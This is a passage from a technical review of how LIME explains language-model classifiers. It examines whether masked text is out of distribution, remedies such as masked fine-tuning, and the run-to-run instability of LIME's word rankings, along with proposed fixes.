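| Average length in tokens | 20 | 24 | 299 |
| Accuracy on intact text | 87.8% | 90.9% | 69.1% |
| Points lost with one token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Points lost on LIME's samples | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token does little harm to the classifiers' accuracy, and Pham and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out hardly needs more natural text. LIME's samples do more harm. The classifiers labeled about 71% of them correctly for SST and 65% for e-SNLI, which is still well above chance with two and three possible labels, respectively.

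Some of these losses occur because deletion removes evidence, not because the text becomes strange. One e-SNLI example pairs "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" with "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and the correct label is contradiction. Without "cars" and "racing", the second sentence no longer contradicts the first. Even a perfect reader would then change the answer, which would be scored as an error. The drop in accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the loss caused by strange text, provided that the strangeness never helps the classifier by luck.

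Accuracy also counts every sample equally, while LIME gives badly damaged texts less weight. And because accuracy records only whether the top label is correct, it stays the same if that label's probability, which LIME fits, falls from 0.95 to 0.55.

Nor does a loss of confidence necessarily spoil an explanation. Suppose that damage alone lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.02 for each missing word, whichever word it is. For a text of $d$ words with mask vector $z$, this adds

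$$-0.02\Big(d-\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_j\Big)=-0.02\,d+0.02\sum_{j=1}^{d}z_j$$

to the output. A linear surrogate can represent this exactly (the ridge penalty hardly matters here), so its intercept falls by $0.02\,d$ and every coefficient rises by 0.02. Words with no influence now appear to support the prediction, and a word with a true coefficient of −0.01 changes sign, but the order of the coefficients from highest to lowest stays the same. The harm is greater if the damage depends on which word is missing. A verb might then get a large coefficient merely because the sentence falls apart without it. The accuracy figures are compatible with either case.

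Tests on larger models have the same ambiguity. *DMDIntel* checks its attributions by blanking out the words that each method ranks highest and recording how far the model's accuracy and confidence fall. Its own method comes first or second on every model family and dataset. A large fall may mean that the method found the evidence or that whitespace in those places disrupts the model, and the score does not separate the two.

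### Why training does not settle the output for a masked text

Many researchers object to deleted and masked text because nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. Asking what the model would have predicted if masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

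Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But, as with the classifier trained on single words, the output for an unfamiliar input also depends on the model prior and the random seed. The prior is the set of tendencies that come from the model's design and training settings, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both have some influence even on familiar inputs, though the training data can outweigh them there. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that depends on the prior and the seed socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

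Suppose two copies of that single-word classifier differ only in their random seed and agree on every word in the training data, but not on [MASK]. With invented outputs for the probability of "positive":

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "superb" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Output for "dreadful" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Output for [MASK] | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attribution of "superb" | +0.48 | +0.08 |
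| Attribution of "dreadful" | −0.48 | −0.88 |

Copy B's explanations suggest that it responds far more strongly to negative words than to positive ones, but the two copies behave identically on every word either was trained to classify. In the formula for LIME on a one-layer attention model, each coefficient contains the value vector of the replacement token, so the same weakness appears in longer texts.

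BERT's response to [MASK] is less arbitrary than this, since pretraining gave the token a meaning. But the layer that turns BERT's internal vectors into a label is added after pretraining and starts from random weights, so it learns to handle masked texts only if someone includes them in the further training.

The argument shows that seeds and priors can influence attributions, but not by how much. Hase and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds for each condition, but their main experiments compare accuracy and explanation scores, not how much the attributions for one sentence vary between seeds. The argument also depends on what people expect, and they acknowledge that different groups may read these explanations differently.

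### Comparing the replacements on the same missing words

Hase and colleagues separated the effect of the replacement from the loss of evidence by removing the same randomly chosen tokens in five ways and comparing how often the classifier was still right. Because the missing words are identical, any difference in accuracy must come from how they were removed. The five methods were deletion, [MASK], a zero embedding, blocked attention and averaging over words that another model predicts for the gap. The team tested BERT and RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, and on SST-2, a version of the film-review task, with 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens removed.

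Blocked attention and [MASK] did best. The table gives the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best method:

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |

Other gaps were wider. For BERT on SST-2, a zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK], and averaging over predicted words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Deletion, which LIME uses by default, was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Hase and colleagues recommend blocked attention or [MASK] for models without special training, and they ran LIME with blocked attention in their experiments.

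The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the methods also differ in how much information they leave about the gap. [MASK] shows where a word is missing, and blocked attention at least keeps the other words in their places, but deletion leaves no sign of how many words are missing or where. Part of deletion's deficit could therefore come from lost information about word positions. Predicted words may instead add false evidence. The ranking also does not show that the best replacement is harmless, since all five could be unfamiliar to the model to different degrees.

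### Training models on masked text

If the problem is that the model wasn't trained on masked text, the obvious remedy is to include some in training. Hase and colleagues do this in a method they call Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They choose those tokens at random, because choosing them with an explanation method could take thousands of queries per text.

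They tested the effect on masked text with BERT on SNLI, using every replacement except predicted words, which would have been too slow. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. The only difference they still found significant was 2.2 points, between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of tokens removed. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

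The gain of 22.9 points is the best evidence here that unfamiliarity is a large part of the problem. The masked texts contain the same words before and after the extra training, so missing words cannot explain why the ordinary models did so much worse on them. The figure may still overstate the harm from unfamiliarity, because training on fragments also teaches a model to guess from the remaining words, and the ordinary models may never have used those clues.

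Explanation scores changed as well. Hase and colleagues scored each explanation by its sufficiency, the confidence lost when only the top-ranked words remain (lower is better), and by its comprehensiveness, the confidence lost when those words disappear (higher is better). LIME's comprehensiveness was lower for the specially trained models on all five datasets in their main results:

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked text |
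|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 |

Hase and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinary models get inflated scores because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some set of words that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They therefore do not conclude that the specially trained models are harder to explain. The scores are also consistent with another possibility, that the extra training taught those models to rely on more words at once, so removing a few really does matter less.

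In the same experiments, LIME did best among the methods that give each word a score. But on sufficiency it lost nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points, to a random search, which drew random sets of words and kept whichever scored highest. Each method could make about 1,000 passes through the model. The random search had an advantage because it used its passes to optimise sufficiency directly, while LIME used them to fit a surrogate. The result shows that LIME's top words are often not the most sufficient set available, which is a narrower failing than being wrong about the model. Only a more refined search, which started from ten random sets and improved each by swapping words, consistently beat random search.

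Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, take the remedy further. They note that even models pretrained with a mask token usually had only 12% or 15% of their tokens masked, whereas tests of explanations mask up to 100%. A model may also forget the token during further training. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random.

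Masked fine-tuning and LIME both draw the amount of text to remove uniformly, so a model fine-tuned this way has been trained on about the same range of missing text as LIME produces, provided that the user replaces words with the mask token instead of deleting them. Counterfactual Training covers only part of that range because its masked copies always lack at least half their tokens.

Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on two sizes of RoBERTa across 16 classification datasets and found no loss of performance on intact text. Performance rose slightly on some tasks, which they attribute to masking discouraging the model from memorising its training data. Training on masked texts alone reduced performance and often failed to converge. Masked fine-tuning also had trouble converging with the larger model on two artificial reasoning tasks, in up to three of five runs, and it needed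 roughly twice as many passes through the data.

In their simplest test, they mask every token. This leaves only the length of the text, so a classifier should do about as well as a baseline that always predicts the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline. With all the evidence gone, a model can fall below the baseline only by responding badly to the masks, so this result avoids the ambiguity in Pham and colleagues' figures. Models trained with masked fine-tuning reached the baseline.

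Anyone can run a version of this test on a closed model with one query. If a sentiment classifier gives a fully masked text a 95% chance of being negative, explanations that use the same mask will be distorted. Shapley values, for instance, divide up the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the fully masked text. For a review that the classifier rates 97% negative, the Shapley values of all the words would sum to only two percentage points.

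For partial masking, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* uses a statistical test to compare the model's internal vectors for masked test inputs with those for a reference set. Masked inputs consistently passed only after masked fine-tuning. An ordinary model came closer to passing on BoolQ, perhaps because the dataset has only 7,542 training examples, which gave the model less time to forget the mask token. A pass means only that the test found no difference, and the test wrongly flagged some fully masked texts.

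After masked fine-tuning, researchers can also score an explanation by masking its top-ranked words, because the model has been trained on masked text. On SST-2, Madsen and colleagues measured how much faster performance fell under this masking than under random masking. Leave-one-out scored 51.6, against 31.8 for integrated gradients, a method based on derivatives, and 12.2 for plain gradients. On an artificial reasoning task, leave-one-out and integrated gradients both scored about 40. LIME was not among the nine methods tested. The comparison favours leave-one-out, which also works by masking. Because the score is invalid for ordinary models, it cannot be compared before and after masked fine-tuning to show whether explanations become more faithful.

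Either remedy changes the model. A developer who trains a classifier this way before deploying it can explain the model people use, as Madsen and colleagues intend. An auditor who retrains a copy of someone else's classifier explains the copy, which may rely on different words from the original. An outsider with only API access can't retrain the model.

Masked fine-tuning also requires a model that already has a mask token, so it cannot be applied directly to models that generate text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* suggests adding such a token in a further round of pretraining, or telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that [REDACTED] marks missing content. The second option works through an API, and the placeholder at least has a familiar meaning because redacted documents exist in ordinary text. However, an explanation would then describe the model's behaviour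 under an instruction that the original prompt did not contain.

### Is a mask token a neutral baseline?

Two recent papers on large language models treat the problem of out-of-distribution masked text as solved. They are Qin and colleagues' study and a companion paper from the same university group, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Both break a model's output down into interactions, which are effects that appear only when a particular set of words is present together, such as "green" and "hand" in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Computing interactions requires outputs for masked texts, as LIME does. Both papers accept that replacing an input with zeros or an average can create out-of-distribution signals, but they state that a dedicated [MASK] token removes a word's meaning "without introducing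 out-of-distribution artifacts".

This view has some support. Using a single placeholder treats every word the same way, and [MASK] was one of the two best replacements for BERT and RoBERTa. These studies also leave much of the prompt unchanged. Wang and colleagues mask only 13 selected words of an instruction, and Qin and colleagues keep the template around each multiple-choice question intact.

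But the models in these studies generate text, and the tokens that Qin and colleagues list for them are the borrowed ones described earlier. The end-of-document marker is an especially odd choice for a neutral baseline. It separates unrelated documents in training data, so a model can learn that the words before it have little bearing on the words after it. For example, if the marker replaces "NOT" in the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", the model may discount the first half of the question in addition to losing "NOT".

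Neither paper's discussion of masking includes a measurement to back the statement, and the theorem at the centre of both papers cannot supply one. It defines the interaction of a set of words $S$ as

$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(x_{S'}),$$

where $v(x_{S'})$ is the model's output when only the words in $S'$ remain. Adding up the interactions reproduces the output for every masked text exactly. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any replacement token, however badly chosen. Qin and colleagues also rely on a proof that a small number of interactions account for most of the output. One of its conditions is that the model performs well on masked inputs and grows more confident as fewer words are masked, which is close to what is in dispute. They do confirm the conclusion by experiment, since the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced the outputs. That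 shows the outputs for masked text have a compact description. It does not show that they reflect how the model processes intact text.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the opposite position, that a model must be trained on missing tokens before anyone can use missing tokens as a baseline. Models that only predict the next token get no such training. Their alternative, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked. They say this teaches it a representation of "no information at this position", so that masked words are familiar from training. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B and so has an interest in the argument. It reports average benchmark performance within about 10% of open models of similar size that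 took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. The proposal does not help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

Even a trained mask token may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 mask tokens to the inputs of several diffusion language models and used gradients to measure how sensitive the predicted answer was to each token. The answer was markedly more sensitive to the added masks than to the ordinary words, including the 50 words closest to the answer. This is limited evidence about LIME. A diffusion model treats a mask as a position still to be filled, so 50 extra masks may suggest a longer answer, unlike a single gap in the middle of a sentence. Gradients also measure the response to tiny changes in a token's vector, which need not affect the final answer. The Dream family of models had high gradients on the masks without a matching loss of performance.

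Another reply is that a model's behaviour on strange inputs is still its behaviour, which follows from Hase and colleagues' point that the cause of a changed output is never in doubt. This is a good answer for some purposes. A company that runs a classifier on speech transcripts with gaps needs to know what the classifier does when words are missing, and so does anyone checking whether spammers could evade a filter by dropping words. The masked texts in these cases resemble inputs the model will receive in use, and the placeholder should match the gaps in those inputs.

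The reply is less helpful to someone who wants to know why a model labelled an intact review negative. LIME's coefficients would correctly describe how the output changes as UNKWORDZ or an end-of-document marker replaces more of the review. But they explain the original label only if the model handles partly masked reviews much as it handles the intact one. For ordinary fine-tuned models, the fully masked test contradicts that assumption in the extreme case where every word is replaced.

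## Experiments that repeat a LIME run or slightly change its input

Even if a language model handled every masked text sensibly, LIME would query it on only a random sample of the possible masks, and each run would draw a different sample. Two runs on the same review can therefore produce different lists of important words, with no obvious reason to prefer either.

Researchers call this variation between identical runs instability, but they also use the word when an explanation changes because a user altered LIME's settings or slightly reworded the text. The settings include the number of samples and the bandwidth, and changing the bandwidth can even reverse a coefficient's sign. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines explanations as stable if repeated calls under the same conditions give statistically equal results. In *Are Your Explanations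 Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), a stable method is one that gives similar explanations for similar texts.

Two LIME runs that differ only in their random seed estimate the same coefficients, so if they disagree, at least one is inaccurate. Runs with different bandwidths describe different neighbourhoods, so their explanations may disagree and both be correct. When the input is reworded, the model may rely on different words, in which case the explanation should change. Below, "stability" means only agreement between runs that differ in their random seed. This definition assumes that the model always returns the same output for the same text, which models that generate text often do not.

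### How a new seed changes the explanation

A text with 20 distinct words has 1,048,576 possible masks, and a default LIME run of 5,000 samples covers less than 0.5% of them. The explanation changes with the random seed when a linear surrogate cannot match the model, as with "not good", where the effect of "good" depends on "not". Each run then averages over a different set of mismatches. If the model simply added up a score for each word, 21 well-chosen masks would determine every coefficient exactly, and all seeds would give the same answer apart from a slight effect of the ridge penalty.

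We can estimate how much this matters. For a text of 20 distinct words at the default bandwidth, the standard error of a coefficient (its typical variation between runs) works out at roughly

$$\frac{2.7\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\sigma$ is the typical gap between the model's output and the surrogate's. The calculation assumes that the gap is about as large for lightly masked texts as for heavily masked ones. With $\sigma=0.2$ and 5,000 samples, the standard error is 0.008.

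An error of that size hardly affects a word with a coefficient of 0.30. It matters a great deal for words that are nearly tied. Suppose two words have true coefficients of 0.050 and 0.045:

| Samples | Standard error of each coefficient | Chance that two runs rank the pair differently |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.024 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 44% |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 14% |
| 500,000 | 0.0008 | Almost 0 |

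At the default setting, the order of the two words is practically random in each run. If only one of them fits in the last place on the list, one run will show the first word and another run the second, even though all the coefficients barely changed.

LIME's rule for choosing words amplifies small differences. By default, the LIME package fits a linear model to all the words and keeps the ten with the largest coefficients. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds words one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit, so an early choice can affect later ones. Lasso, the rule in the 2016 paper, also adds words in sequence as its penalty weakens. Statisticians have shown that it tends to add irrelevant features early.

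After choosing the words, the software fits the surrogate again using only those. The refit matters because the masks don't remove words independently. In a text of 20 distinct words, the presence of one word has a correlation of about 0.30 with the presence of another, or 0.14 with the default weights. When a word drops out of the list, the remaining words take over a little of its effect, so their coefficients shift too.

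LIME's selection of top words is less stable for long texts. The standard error of each word's weight stays about the same for a given $\sigma$, since LIME's sampling depends on the share of words removed. But a longer text spreads the same total effect over more words, so more of them nearly tie around the cut-off.

### The theoretical guarantee on sample size

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients settle down if the number of samples is large enough. For a model whose outputs never exceed $M$ in size, they show that the coefficients fall within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limiting values, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if

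$$n\gtrsim\max\left\{M^2d^9e^{10/\nu^2},\;Md^5e^{5/\nu^2}\right\}\frac{\log(8d/\eta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the formula leaves out numerical constants. At the default bandwidth of $\nu=0.25$, $1/\nu^2$ is 16, so the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ is $e^{160}$, or about $10^{69}$. For a text of 20 distinct words and a model that outputs probabilities, getting within 0.1 of the limit with 95% confidence would take around $10^{84}$ samples, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The required number is still very large with a wide bandwidth, because even if all samples count equally, the factor $d^9$ alone is about $5\times10^{11}$ for the same text.

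The bound gives a number of samples that is guaranteed to be enough, but LIME may need fewer. By the rough formula above, with $\sigma=0.2$, about a thousand samples would achieve the same accuracy. The coefficients from Mardaoui and Garreau's default runs on simple models also stayed close to the predicted values.

Much of the excess seems to come from treating rare cases as typical. The factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$ equals $1/w^{20}$, where $w$ is the weight of an empty text, 0.0003 at the default settings. Few samples have weights close to that low. The theorem shows that LIME converges, but at the default settings it is not useful for choosing a sample size or judging whether a particular run has converged.

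### Repeated runs on newsgroup posts

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) repeated LIME runs on posts from the newsgroup collection used in the original LIME paper. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word separately and combines the scores, to distinguish posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. The classifier labeled 92% of test posts correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on each post they examined and recorded the three words that lasso selected in each run.

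For one post, all 100 runs chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", so the explanation of this text classifier was clearly stable. This is close to the easiest possible case, because a linear surrogate can closely approximate a classifier that scores words separately, and because each explanation contains only three words.

In a second experiment, on posts about Christianity and atheism, Zhang and colleagues recorded the six words LIME selected in each run, and the selection could change between runs. Many of the words LIME often selected had no evident connection with religion. The researchers count this as a further source of uncertainty, but it is separate from instability, because the classifier may in fact rely on a strange word, as with "Posting" in the original LIME paper.

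Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest on tabular data to imitate a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. So LIME can give repeatable results on non-linear models too, at least when a few features clearly outweigh the rest. None of these experiments used a language model.

### Measuring how far two lists agree

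To compare explanations of language models, Burger and colleagues needed a number for the similarity of two ranked lists. They chose rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more importance to agreement near the top. Let $A_k$ be the share of the first $k$ words that both lists have in common. Then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{k-1}A_k,$$

where $p$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share nothing. The lower $p$ is, the more the score depends on the first few words. At $p=0.8$, about 97% of the weight falls on the top ten. Swapping the first two words lowers the score from 1 to 0.80, whereas swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.996.

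Many older measures of rank agreement require both lists to contain the same items, which LIME's lists often don't. RBO has no such requirement, but its values are hard to interpret without knowing $p$. Suppose one run returns "dull, plot, slow, acting, long" and another returns "plot, dull, slow, acting, ending". Common measures score this pair very differently:

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
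| Share of the five words in common | 0.80 |
| Jaccard index (words in both lists divided by words in either) | 0.67 |
| RBO with $p=0.8$ | 0.72 |
| RBO with $p=0.35$ | 0.35 |

The rank-biased overlap (RBO) figures assume that agreement beyond the fifth word would continue at the same rate. Setting RBO's p parameter to about 0.35 puts 95% of the weight on the top two words, as Burger and colleagues did for their shortest texts when they tested rewordings. Percentages from studies that used different measures are therefore not comparable.

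None of these measures accounts for the sizes of the coefficients either, so Visani and colleagues propose reporting two indices. One is the average share of features that pairs of runs have in common, and the other tests whether a feature's coefficients differ across runs by more than sampling error would explain. They developed and applied the indices on tabular credit data.

### Repeated runs on language models

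Burger and colleagues first compared LIME's explanation of a text using the default 5,000 samples with its explanations of the same text using other sample sizes. The average similarity was 82%, 84% and 71.5% on three datasets.

Burger and colleagues interpreted such figures in opposite ways in two versions of their paper. Their first draft reported mean similarities of 80% to 82% for three combinations of model and dataset and 67% for BERT on film reviews, each for one arbitrarily chosen document. They concluded that LIME "possesses inherent stability" and that 5,000 samples suit texts of short to moderate length. In the published version, they treat similar figures as evidence that LIME is "inherently unstable". No agreed threshold separates stable from unstable, and they acknowledge in the draft that the choice is a matter of personal judgement. At $p=0.8$, swapping the top two words lowers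 the similarity to 80%.

The comparison also mixes a change of seed with a change of settings. In the draft, the number of samples ranged from 1,000 to 10,000. An explanation from 1,000 samples has a larger error than a default one, so it typically differs from a default explanation by about 1.7 times as much as two default explanations differ from each other. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation would change if a user ran LIME again with the same settings.

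A later experiment in the published version comes closer to that. It includes a baseline that reruns LIME on unedited text and records how many of the top words survive. The models were DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), BERT and RoBERTa, and the tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, matching descriptions of symptoms to diagnoses, and classifying short texts by gender. The ranges below cover the three models:

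| | Film reviews | Symptoms | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 230 | 29 | 11 |
| Samples per run | 4,500 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Top words compared | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Share kept after a rerun | 82–83% | 76–88% | 87–93% |
| Share kept after random synonym swaps | 78–84% | 77–85% | 72–79% |
| Share kept after targeted synonym swaps | 72–75% | 67–74% | 71–78% |

For film reviews, a rerun changed slightly less than one of the top five words on average. This moderate variation would matter to someone who cares whether a particular word is on the list, but most of the list would usually stay the same. Stability figures need to be reported with text length and list size, because the shortest texts in the table had the fewest words to choose from.

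### Rewording the text

The last two rows of the table show how explanations changed when the input was edited. For the targeted swaps, Burger and colleagues replaced words that LIME had ranked as unimportant with close synonyms, searching for the swaps that changed the explanation most without changing the predicted label. Between 67% and 78% of the top words remained among the top words. Averaged over models and datasets, this share was about 15% lower in relative terms than after rerunning LIME on the unchanged input, and the ranks moved more than twice as much in total.

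Part of this change would have happened without any rewording. On film reviews and symptom descriptions, random synonym swaps left about as many top words in place as rerunning LIME on the same text did, so for those tasks the measure hardly distinguishes an ordinary rewording from a new seed. In texts of 11 tokens, where one word is a large part of the whole, random swaps had a clear effect beyond that of a rerun.

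Even a clear effect could come from the model rather than LIME, because the model received a different text. Burger and colleagues leave open how much the model contributes. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the model's contribution from LIME's. They explained the predictions of BERT and two older kinds of neural network on four datasets, using 200 masked texts per explanation. In one condition, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, so any change had to pass through the model. In the other, they left the input unchanged and added noise to the model's output probabilities, which they then rescaled to sum to 1.

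Adding noise to the input changed LIME's ranking of the words, and more noise changed it more. Adding noise to the outputs changed neither the ranking nor the top five words, even at the highest noise level. Two methods based on Shapley values behaved the same way. Tang and colleagues conclude that fragile explanations are more likely to come mainly from the model than from the explanation method.

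The result for output noise may follow from arithmetic, though. Let $P_k$ be the model's probability for class $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ the noise added to it. Since the original probabilities sum to 1, the rescaled output is

$$\widetilde P_k=\frac{P_k+\varepsilon_k}{1+\sum_i\varepsilon_i}.$$

If every masked text receives the same noise, the noise only multiplies all the outputs by one constant and adds another. The regression then multiplies every coefficient by the same number, so their order of size cannot change. In describing their method, Tang and colleagues do not specify whether they drew new noise for each masked text. If they did, it would be surprising that nothing changed. Their lowest noise level had a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 samples, this would add an error of about 0.1 to each coefficient even in a text of 20 words, which should change how most words rank.

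Tang and colleagues also simulated sets of 200 masks and computed the regression's condition number, which indicates how strongly it can magnify errors in its data. For sentences of 20 words the number was always between 5 and 7, and for 20 to 40 words it was mostly below 13, well under the value of 30 that they cite as a sign of trouble. This is evidence that correlation between the masks is too weak to make the regression unstable. The coefficients may still be imprecise, because sampling error remains even in a stable regression.

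None of these tests draws a new set of masks, so they cannot show what causes two runs on the same text and model to disagree. Such runs differ only in their masks. The model still influences how much the seed matters, because the size of the gap $\sigma$ depends on how far the model's behaviour departs from a sum of word scores. For reworded texts, the conclusion that the model matters is plausible, and the result for input noise supports it. But adding noise to word vectors is a poor substitute for using a synonym, because the altered vectors usually don't correspond to any word.

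### More samples, averages and fixed seeds

The simplest remedy is to take more samples. This works on text as it does on other data, but slowly. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so making the result ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many queries. Burger and colleagues found that the benefit of adding samples diminished rapidly, and they settled on 1,500 to 4,500 depending on text length. They did not test numbers far above 5,000 because that would have taken too long. If a commercial model charges by the query, settling the order of two minor words is not worth the cost of 500,000 samples.

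For short texts, a better option is to query the model on every possible mask and weight each mask by how often LIME would have drawn it. This gives the limiting coefficients with no random error. A text with 12 distinct words has only 4,096 masks, fewer than the default number of samples. Burger and colleagues' gender texts averaged 11 tokens, so this would be feasible for many of them. Each additional distinct word doubles the number of queries, which exceeds a million at 20 words.

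Averaging the coefficients from several runs has about the same effect as pooling their samples. Ten runs of 5,000 samples are roughly as accurate as one run of 50,000 and take as much computation, but the spread across separate runs also shows which words are consistently on the list and which are there by chance. The average should include all the coefficients, because averaging only the displayed lists would count a word as zero whenever it narrowly missed the cut. An earlier study by Lee and colleagues (2019) also averaged explanations, but for images.

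*Green LIME* notes that fixing the random seed makes every run identical. This is good practice for reproducibility, but it does not make the explanation more accurate. If one user fixes the seed at 1 and a colleague fixes it at 2, each will see the same list on every run, but one user's list may differ from the other's. A fixed seed can even make matters worse by hiding the variation that would have warned them that the explanation was unstable.

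### Testing whether the sample is large enough

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) propose S-LIME (Stabilized-LIME), a method for deciding when to stop sampling. It is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' method of the same name. Zhou and colleagues' method runs lasso and pauses each time a feature is about to enter the surrogate. It then compares the two leading candidates by their correlation with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain, and tests whether the leader would probably stay ahead if the experiment were repeated.

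Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two estimated correlations and $\hat s^2$ the estimated variance of a single sample's contribution to their difference. The method accepts the leader if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because both the present run and the imagined repeat have sampling error. If the lead is too small, the method estimates how many samples would make it convincing, generates them and starts the selection again. For example, if the lead is 0.5 times the square root in the formula when $n$ is 1,000, the method will ask for about 10,800 samples.

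Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tabular data. The table below shows the average Jaccard index between the first $k$ features across 20 repeated runs, for a random forest that classifies breast tumours and for a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records:

| First $k$ features | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
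| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The improvement is large, but LIME always used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. 1,000 samples were very few for the sepsis model, which had 600 features (25 measurements at 24 points in time). The comparison therefore does not show that S-LIME beats ordinary LIME with the same number of samples. S-LIME's contribution is a way to detect when the sample is too small.

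The procedure should work on text, since it needs only masks and outputs. The main obstacle would be near-ties. If two words matter equally, no sample is large enough to rank them, so Zhou and colleagues cap the sample size. A long review with dozens of minor words would often reach that cap, and reporting the tie would then be more informative than running more queries.

### Choosing the samples better

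Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to the weights it gives samples rather than to the number of samples. In one of their examples, explanations of the same image from two random seeds had a Jaccard index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples each. LIME keeps or hides each segment of an image with equal probability, so most samples lose about half the image and get almost no weight. For an image with 20 segments, only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible masks hide at most one segment. About one in three runs of 16,384 samples would include such a mask.

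Their method, GLIME, builds the weights into the sampling. The version equivalent to LIME keeps each segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is now the kernel width, and then weights all samples equally. At a width of 0.5, each segment is kept with probability 0.98, so nearly every sampled image is close to the original. The explanation converges to the same limit as LIME's but needs far fewer samples.

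Tan and colleagues developed the method for images. It would help much less with text, because LIME's text sampler already draws many lightly masked texts and the default weights fall slowly as more words are removed. The method could be adapted to text by choosing each number of missing words with probability proportional to the weight it would have received. For a text of 20 distinct words, this would reduce the number of queries needed for a given accuracy by about 30%, under the same assumptions as the standard error above. That would be useful, but with the same number of queries, the variation between runs would fall by only about a sixth. Tan and colleagues' other versions add small continuous noise to the input, which is impossible with words.

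*Green LIME* goes further and chooses most of the samples deliberately. It uses the design of experiments, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that estimate a model's coefficients as precisely as possible. The method finds the best few points around the input, then adds small random variations of them. It was tested on a curve with a single numerical input. At each of 11 points on the curve, the test compared 100 LIME explanations with 100 from the new method, using ten samples for each explanation. The new method had a lower average error at ten of the points. At the remaining point, on the edge of the data, its error was about a third higher than LIME's.

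An equivalent for text would choose a balanced set of masks. *Green LIME* suggests that its approach would also work for images, where LIME switches segments on and off in the same way. But the theory behind the design assumes that the linear surrogate's systematic error is negligible. For language models that error is often large, and it makes the explanation depend on which masks are chosen. A designed set of masks would still give repeatable results, but every run could be skewed towards the combinations in the design.

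### Using information from outside the sample

Another approach is to combine the sample with something that does not change between runs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior estimate of each coefficient and updates it with the new samples. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, the result is

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta.$$

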